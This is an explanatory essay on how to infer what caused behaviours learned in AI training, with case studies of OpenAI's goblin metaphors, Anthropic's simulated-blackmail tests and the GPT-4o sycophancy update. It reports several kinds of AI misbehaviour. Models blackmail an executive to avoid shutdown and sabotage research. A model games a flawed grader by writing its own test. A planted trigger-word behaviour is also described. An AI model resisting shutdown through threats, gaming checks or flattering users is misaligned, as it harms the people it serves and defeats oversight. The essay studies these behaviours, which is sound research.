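Suppose half of the users in each of two companies' logs ask for reassurance. Users at the first company would ask for it whatever the model was like, while users at the second ask because the model is warm. The logs can be identical, and so can every replay, but a less warm model would receive different requests only at the second company.

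Rege's proof uses a two-round process. The learner's state θ is 0 if the first event has its normal weight and −1 if the learner ignores it. In the second round, the environment produces a 1 with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−γθ</sup>) and a 0 otherwise, and this number is the final result. When θ is 0, the probability is 50% whatever γ is, so γ can't be inferred from the data. Replay shows no effect because it keeps the second number fixed. But if the learner ignores the first event, the probability of a 1 stays at 50% when γ is 0 and falls to 1.8% when γ is 4.

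The records can be enough if the learner influences later data only through its choice of actions, and the company knows the probabilities of those actions. For a language model, the prompts and the scoring of any given reply must not otherwise depend on the model's current weights. The company can then give each recorded continuation a weight equal to

Λ = product of (changed learner's probability of the action ÷ original learner's probability of it),

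taken over all later actions. In the bandit example, the learner that ignores the first payout is half as likely to pull lever 1 in the second round and 1.5 times as likely to pull lever 2. Weighting the replay results by 0.5 and 1.5 turns the 51.6% into 27.5%, the same answer as recollection.

This also requires *overlap*, meaning that the original learner could have generated any continuation that the changed learner could. If the original learner had never pulled lever 2, the company would have no record of what follows a pull. The company also has to know the update rule and be able to work out each continuation's final result.

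Even when these conditions hold, the weights can be impractical for language models. If the changed model makes each token of a 1,000-token reply 1% more likely, that reply gets a weight of about 21,000. A few replies would then dominate the estimate. The method also requires the distribution of continuations, and a single training run supplies only one continuation.

The condition allows prompts and scores to depend on the recorded history. For example, a curriculum can move to harder problems once the recorded scores pass 80%. But an engineer would violate the condition by trying out the current model privately and then rewriting the prompts, because the prompts would then depend on the weights in a way the records don't contain.

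### Replaying a real run

Replay can fail even as a test of direct effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the replies from a 1,000-step reinforcement learning run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then repeated the same updates on the same replies. The replayed model's score on mathematics problems improved at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. If the team had also removed a reward, it might have blamed the collapse on the removal. A replay experiment therefore needs an unchanged replay as a control.

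The researchers attribute the failure to subtracting the average reward from each reply's reward, which makes training raise the probability of above-average replies and lower the probability of the others. The subtraction doesn't change the expected update when the model wrote the replies itself. But once small numerical differences separate the replayed model from the one that wrote the replies, the subtraction pushes the two further apart. Correcting for the difference between the probabilities the two models gave the replies delayed the failure until about step 600.

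A simpler kind of replay worked much better. When Sheng and colleagues trained the base model to imitate every saved reply, right or wrong, in the original order, its scores stayed within an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run's on four benchmarks. But this method ignores the rewards, so it can't show what would happen if a team changed them.

When the model trained on the replies in reverse order, its score on one mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it reached earlier replies. Its performance depended mostly on the replies it had trained on recently. If a team makes an early change and then replays the original later replies, those replies may largely undo the change's effect, even if the effect would have lasted in a model that trained on its own replies.

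Training the base model repeatedly on only the last of the 1,000 batches brought it within one percentage point of the original model's final performance on three benchmarks. The original model couldn't have written the replies in that batch without training on the first 999, even though replaying the last batch alone makes that earlier training seem unnecessary.

*Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) also found that the source of the data matters. A model that imitated correct replies saved from specialist models scored 57.6, while one that imitated its own correct replies scored 51.5.

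A team can measure the two routes separately by swapping training data between models. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related design in which one agent generates data and a second trains on the same batches. In the warmth example, the company could also train the original model from step 100 on replies written by the model that never had the reward. If the behaviour rate were then 9%, the difference in replies would account for 4 points in either model (13 − 9 and 12 − 8), and the difference in weights at step 100 would account for 1 point.

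### Tracing a planted behaviour

Finding the replies that taught a behaviour is harder than measuring the effect of replies someone already suspects. Nautiyal tested several attribution methods with BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments in which the researcher plants a behaviour and so knows its cause. Nautiyal taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by briefly fine-tuning it on ten examples. In the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, half of the replies could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT", and the replies that earned it are the known cause.

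The attribution methods compared the gradient of each training step with the gradient for producing "QZXBT". As a control, Nautiyal ranked the steps by the size of their gradients alone. The table gives the share of top-ranked replies that had earned the bonus.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
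| Random | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

The aimed methods did much better than random ranking, but ranking by gradient size did slightly better still on two of the three seeds. The training algorithm compares four replies to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if they all get the same reward. The bonus made the rewards differ, so steps with bonuses tended to have larger gradients. The aimed methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something. They couldn't distinguish replies within a step, because all of those replies shared one gradient.

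Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each reply, using newly generated replies because the logs didn't contain the original text. The only attribution method that Nautiyal tested in this way compares the directions of gradients. After an adjustment for fluency, it separated replies with and without "QZXBT" with scores of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance. The scores for gradient size were 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. With a new set of replies from the second model, the score for gradient direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so neither measure was reliable.

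One signal was consistent across all three seeds. The gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone had cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with a target built from places where the model had actually used the word. A target built by putting the word at the start of an artificial reply gave values near zero or below. This suggests that attribution might work better on individual tokens than on whole replies. However, the signal doesn't yet identify which training replies were responsible, and a habit like flattery has no single token to look for.

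BehaviorTrace is a single-author preprint about one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. It can't show that attribution fails in large models, and the link between bonuses and gradient size may be weaker with other algorithms. Results also varied widely between seeds. With identical settings, the three models answered 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts with "QZXBT". The control is still worth adopting, because a method that can't outperform gradient size hasn't been shown to detect the behaviour.

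The evidence that the bonuses caused the behaviour comes from an earlier, similar set-up in which the bonuses were available throughout training. Removing the replies that had earned bonuses and retraining lowered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of other replies had no effect. Nautiyal doesn't say whether the retrained models wrote new replies, so these drops could be replay or recollection effects.

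### Which responses belong to the effect?

The earlier model of training, W := f(D, R, S), treats the data D as something the reward R can't affect. In reinforcement learning, removing the reward also changes the data, which seems to violate the assumption of independent mechanisms. Dividing training into rounds restores it:

W<sub>1</sub> := f<sub>1</sub>(D<sub>1</sub>, R, S)

D<sub>2</sub> := d(W<sub>1</sub>, S)

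W<sub>2</sub> := f<sub>2</sub>(W<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>, S)

Setting R to 0 now changes W<sub>1</sub>, which changes the later data D<sub>2</sub>, but the equation for D<sub>2</sub> stays the same. Both methods set R to 0, but recollection then solves all three equations, while replay holds D<sub>2</sub> at its actual value.

The assumption fails if something responds to the change in a way the equations leave out. For example, a team may retrain its reward model (a model that scores replies) on the chatbot's latest replies, or lower the learning rate when training becomes unstable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes loops in which a model's earlier predictions affect its validation data, which developers often use to choose a checkpoint. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that errors in an early model affect the data used to train later models, and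 therefore how much later updates vary. A team therefore needs several complete runs to judge how certain the result is, because the number of replies in one run is a poor guide.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) separates data shifts caused by a model from those with outside causes, such as the seasons or a new policy. If users ask more tax questions in April, both the changed model and its control should get them. A company that trains one model in March and the other in April would mistake the effect of tax season for an effect of the reward.

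Whether to include the responses that the change does cause depends on the question. Suppose a team always releases the checkpoint with the highest helpfulness score. That checkpoint is step 1,000 with the warmth reward and step 600 without it. The table gives invented rates at which the model agrees with false claims.

| | Step 600 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With the reward | 9% | 14% |
| Without the reward | 6% | 11% |

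The reward raised the released model's rate from 6% to 14%, partly by changing which checkpoint was chosen. With the checkpoint held at step 1,000, it raised the rate only from 11% to 14%. If the company's limit is 10%, the reward put the released model over the limit, but the model at step 1,000 would have been over the limit even without the reward.

A team deciding whether to use the reward again should include the choice of checkpoint in its comparison, as long as it will choose the same way next time. A researcher studying what the reward teaches a model should compare the two runs at the same step. An auditor asking why the company released a model over the limit needs both figures, because most of the increase came from the company's rule for selecting checkpoints.

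The team's response to a change can also hide its effect. If the team notices the flattery and adds honesty training until the flattery rate returns to normal, the total effect of the reward on that rate is zero. Keeping the honesty training the same in both runs would show that the reward still makes the model more likely to flatter, which matters if the team later drops the honesty training.

Automatic responses are easy to include because the team can run the same curriculum or selection rule on both models. Human decisions are harder to reproduce. The team can write down its rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance, or ask people to choose one without telling them which run had the reward. But if the original developers chose step 1,000 because they knew about the reward and wanted to show it off, hiding the reward from the people choosing would remove part of the response that the team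 wants to measure.

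## What do developers' explanations of unexpected behaviour establish?

When a released model develops an odd habit, its developer is usually the only organisation that can retrain it, so outsiders have to judge the developer's explanation by whatever it publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have published explanations for goblin metaphors, simulated blackmail and excessive flattery. Neither company has published results from retraining any of the affected models without the suspected cause. They may still have run such tests, because companies do many experiments they never describe. The lack of published results therefore limits what readers can conclude about the cause, but it is weak evidence of what the companies know.

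### Goblin metaphors

From November 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Selecting it added a system prompt with instructions to be a playful, nerdy mentor. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had rewarded this style, but only in replies written with the Nerdy prompt. The company concluded that the reward had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, that the habit had spread to replies without the prompt, and that reusing the models' outputs as training data could strengthen it.

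The first sign was a difference between releases. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures don't point to any particular cause, but a later finding was more specific: Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

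(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78.

This gap doesn't measure the effect of the Nerdy reward, because the comparison includes no model trained without it. The two groups of responses differ in their system prompts and probably in their users, since people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more about fantasy games. Even a model trained without the reward might mention goblins more often when its prompt asks for playful language. These invented figures show two ways the gap could have arisen.

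| Mentions per 10,000 responses | Nerdy prompt | Other prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training with the reward | 156 | 2 | 78 |
| Before, if the prompt created the gap | 78 | 1 | 78 |
| Before, if the reward created the gap | 4 | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI's own tracking supports the prompt as an explanation for the 78-fold gap. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the ratio between them hardly changed. If user traffic resembled those training samples, most of the gap must have come from the prompt, the users or some earlier training. The reward might still have multiplied mentions both with and without the prompt.

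The most direct evidence implicating the reward is OpenAI's audit of how it scored replies. The audit compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by creature words should do so in about half. OpenAI gave neither the number of datasets nor the typical size of the difference, and it singled out this reward because it stood out from the others. The creature replies may also have scored well because they were more playful overall. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the replies would test this, though training on the reward would tend to make goblins more common either way.

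It's less clear that the reward spread the habit to replies without the Nerdy prompt. The habit grew in parallel with and without that prompt, which OpenAI took as a sign of transfer. But another reward or data source that favoured whimsical language under every prompt would produce the same pattern.

Experiments on small models show that a habit trained under one system prompt can transfer to others, depending on the circumstances. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models to mention goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins at a rate of 56.0% with that prompt and 39.4% on average with others. With a prompt called "Playful Mentor", the gap between the training prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit mostly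 did not transfer. This result counts somewhat against OpenAI's explanation, because OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor.

However, the habit spread much further in models that had already learned it. Some models first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt and then trained on goblins again with another prompt. The average gap for the second round was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 for models that skipped the first. OpenAI's models may have been in a similar position if they had already picked up the habit from earlier models' outputs. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by supervised fine-tuning, but they also saw transfer in reinforcement learning, where a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks with one prompt cheated 42–55% of the time with every prompt they tried.

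Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. This shows what happened when the company stopped using a prompt, not what happens when it changes the training. If conversations that would have used Nerdy had instead mentioned goblins at the same rate as all the others, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, whether or not the reward had taught the model to mention them.

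GPT-5.5 provides better evidence about training. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4 wasn't using Nerdy, so the habit no longer needed the prompt. OpenAI also found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, as its feedback-loop explanation predicts. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and it didn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. The reward, the reused outputs or both could explain the increase. If the reused outputs were enough, the reward could have started the habit in earlier models and made little difference to GPT-5.5.

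OpenAI's evidence comes from several sources, and the audit identifies a plausible mechanism. The company also cautiously wrote that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training. The evidence makes a good case that the reward contributed to the habit, but a weaker one that it was the main source of goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI has since both removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, so a future model without goblins won't show which change mattered.

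OpenAI could test its explanation by returning to a checkpoint from before the Nerdy reward and training several models with each of four recipes: with or without the reward, and with or without filtering creature words from the reused outputs. Each model would need to generate its own later data, because the proposed feedback loop depends on that data. If creature mentions in responses without the Nerdy prompt increased just as much in the models trained without the reward, OpenAI's explanation would be wrong. If they increased only in models trained with the reward, and increased less after filtering, both parts of the explanation would be much better supported.

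### Blackmail in simulated companies

In 2025, Anthropic tested how 16 models from several developers would behave as email agents in a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic had deliberately closed off the more honest ways to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of the tests.

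The following year, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* set out two main hypotheses about the cause:

1. Post-training, which covers the stages after pretraining, had accidentally encouraged such behaviour by rewarding the wrong things.
2. The behaviour came from the pretrained model, and post-training had failed to discourage it enough.

Anthropic now believes that the second explanation is largely responsible. When it trained the Claude 4 models, its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no access to tools such as an email account. The company went further in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, naming internet text that portrays AI as evil as the original source of the behaviour and saying that post-training "wasn't making it worse".

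A longer version for researchers, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), divides the first hypothesis in two. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless could have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or the rest of post-training, such as training for capabilities, could have done so.

Some of the best evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining is a baseline in their experiments. They gave a base model a small amount of fine-tuning on generic transcripts, and it chose blackmail more than 60% of the time. That model hadn't gone through Claude 4's full reinforcement learning, so accidental rewards at that stage don't seem necessary for the behaviour. But the transcripts came from a production reinforcement learning run, and the base model may have picked up habits from the model that wrote them, as may have happened with goblins when OpenAI reused model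 outputs. Post-training could also have strengthened a tendency in Claude 4 that pretraining alone would have produced.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model and found that its alignment improved. They took this as evidence against both versions of the first hypothesis. However, they used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so the result is little evidence about the effects of capabilities training. If Claude 4 had learned from coding tasks to pursue a goal by any means available, a run without coding tasks wouldn't show it.

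In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes sabotaged cancer research, and did so more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that a different name weakens the effect of the model's safety training, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. This is good evidence that some of the safety training's effect depends on the name, but the tendency to sabotage could have come from either pretraining or later training.

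Results from other companies' models also give some evidence for both pretraining and post-training as causes. Developers train on much of the same web text, which could explain why models from every developer in Anthropic's study misbehaved in at least some scenarios. But blackmail rates in the main test ranged from about zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 96%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had rates of 15% and 80%. Shared web text can't explain those differences, but post-training might.

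### From remedy to cause

Anthropic relied heavily on the success of its remedies. The first two rows of the table show averages over three tests of Claude Sonnet 4. The last row shows blackmail rates from a separate experiment, so the starting rates differ.

| Additional training | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's values and ethics | 22% | 3% |
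| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

Another remedy used conversations in which Claude advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as many tokens of examples like those in the second row. Kutasov and colleagues also tested which steps in preparing the conversations mattered. In the last step, Claude rewrote each reply to better fit the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When they left out this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. This kind of comparison is the right way to find out why a remedy works, but it doesn't show what went wrong in Claude 4's original training.

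A remedy can work without removing the original cause, because it only has to interrupt the process somewhere. In a coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the program that graded Qwen3-4B's code had a flaw that let the model write its own test and pass it. The model never exploited the flaw before reinforcement learning, but did so in about half of its answers afterwards. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour under its default prompt, cheating fell to at most 0.2%, although the flaw was still there. Someone who inferred the cause from the remedy might blame the missing penalty and never repair the grader.

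Stories about admirable AIs could likewise reduce blackmail whether the tendency came from pretraining or from a badly designed reward. The remedies are better evidence for the other part of Anthropic's second hypothesis, that its safety training had a gap, because adding the supposedly missing training is close to a direct test. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their harmlessness environments, the model improved somewhat faster on the misalignment tests. It never needed the tools, so just seeing them described during safety training seems to help.

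Removing the suspected text from pretraining would directly test the other part, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with smaller models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, and repeated remaining documents to fill the gap. For two others, they kept the original data and added artificial documents about either misaligned or aligned AIs, which made up about 1% of the total. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

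| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, articles | Misaligned choices, textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out ordinary text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions, which supports the idea that such text contributes to misalignment. Adding documents about aligned AIs reduced them by 36 points, so using that reduction to estimate the effect of the filtered text would overstate it by a factor of about 2.6. Adding the documents also worked about equally well with and without filtering, so its success doesn't show whether the training data contained the suspected text.

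These results give only modest support to Anthropic's claim about Claude. Tice and colleagues trained one model of each kind, each taking about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so they couldn't measure variation between seeds. The questions have two options, so the original model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The effect of the text also depended on later training. After identical post-training, the model trained on additional documents about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on the original data. A source of bad behaviour in a base model may therefore have a different effect on the finished assistant.

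Kutasov and colleagues describe training with and without a suspected environment as a normal part of Anthropic's investigations, so the company may well have relevant unpublished results. The most useful experiment would repeat Claude 4's full post-training on several seeds, with and without the capabilities environments, and measure blackmail at successive checkpoints. If the models trained without those environments rarely chose blackmail, Anthropic's explanation would need major revision. If they chose it just as often, capabilities training would be an unlikely cause. Confirming that stories about evil AIs were the source would still require pretraining a comparable model without those stories and giving it the same post-training.

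### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that led ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI first attributed the behaviour, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to having focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more complicated explanation because the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change "had looked beneficial individually", but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

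Testing changes one at a time can easily miss an effect of this kind. Suppose the model can give either an honest or a flattering reply to a false claim, and training settles on whichever scores higher. The primary reward scores the honest reply higher, and each of three changes adds two points to the flattering one. Which reply training settles on depends on how far ahead the honest reply was before the changes.

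| Changes included | Honest reply starts 5 points ahead | Honest reply starts 3 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Honest by 5 | Honest by 3 |
| Any one | Honest by 3 | Honest by 1 |
| Any two | Honest by 1 | Flattering by 1 |
| All three | Flattering by 1 | Flattering by 3 |

Whether the honest reply starts 3 or 5 points ahead, the model stays honest when the team tests each change alone, so every change appears safe. With a 5-point lead, the model also stays honest when the team tests any pair of changes, so removing any one change from the full update would stop the flattery. With a 3-point lead, the flattery would continue after such a removal, because any two changes are enough to cause it. Measuring the scores as well as the behaviour would give an earlier warning, because each change shrinks the honest reply's lead.

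OpenAI's changes weren't all rewards, and its evidence doesn't show that they interacted. Before the launch, OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that measured sycophancy, so a change could have "looked beneficial" while making the model much more flattering. The thumbs-up reward might have caused nearly all of the problem on its own, which would fit OpenAI's first explanation. Trials with users might not have revealed the problem either, since people may like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers thought the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good.

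Withdrawing the update doesn't show which change was responsible either, because it reversed all the changes at once. It restored the earlier model's behaviour within days, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. A complete rollback was still the right response, because users needed a better model quickly and OpenAI could provide one without knowing which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part".

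OpenAI may be able to check its explanation without much new training. It says it often tests adjustments independently before combining them, so it may still have models trained with only one of the changes. Testing those models for sycophancy would show whether any change had a large effect by itself. OpenAI's two accounts don't include such a test.

A fuller experiment would start from the pre-update model and train it with every combination of the three main changes, using several random seeds for each. If flattery stayed low with each change alone but rose sharply with all three, OpenAI's second explanation would be right. If the thumbs-up reward alone produced about as much flattery as the full update, its first explanation would be closer to the truth.
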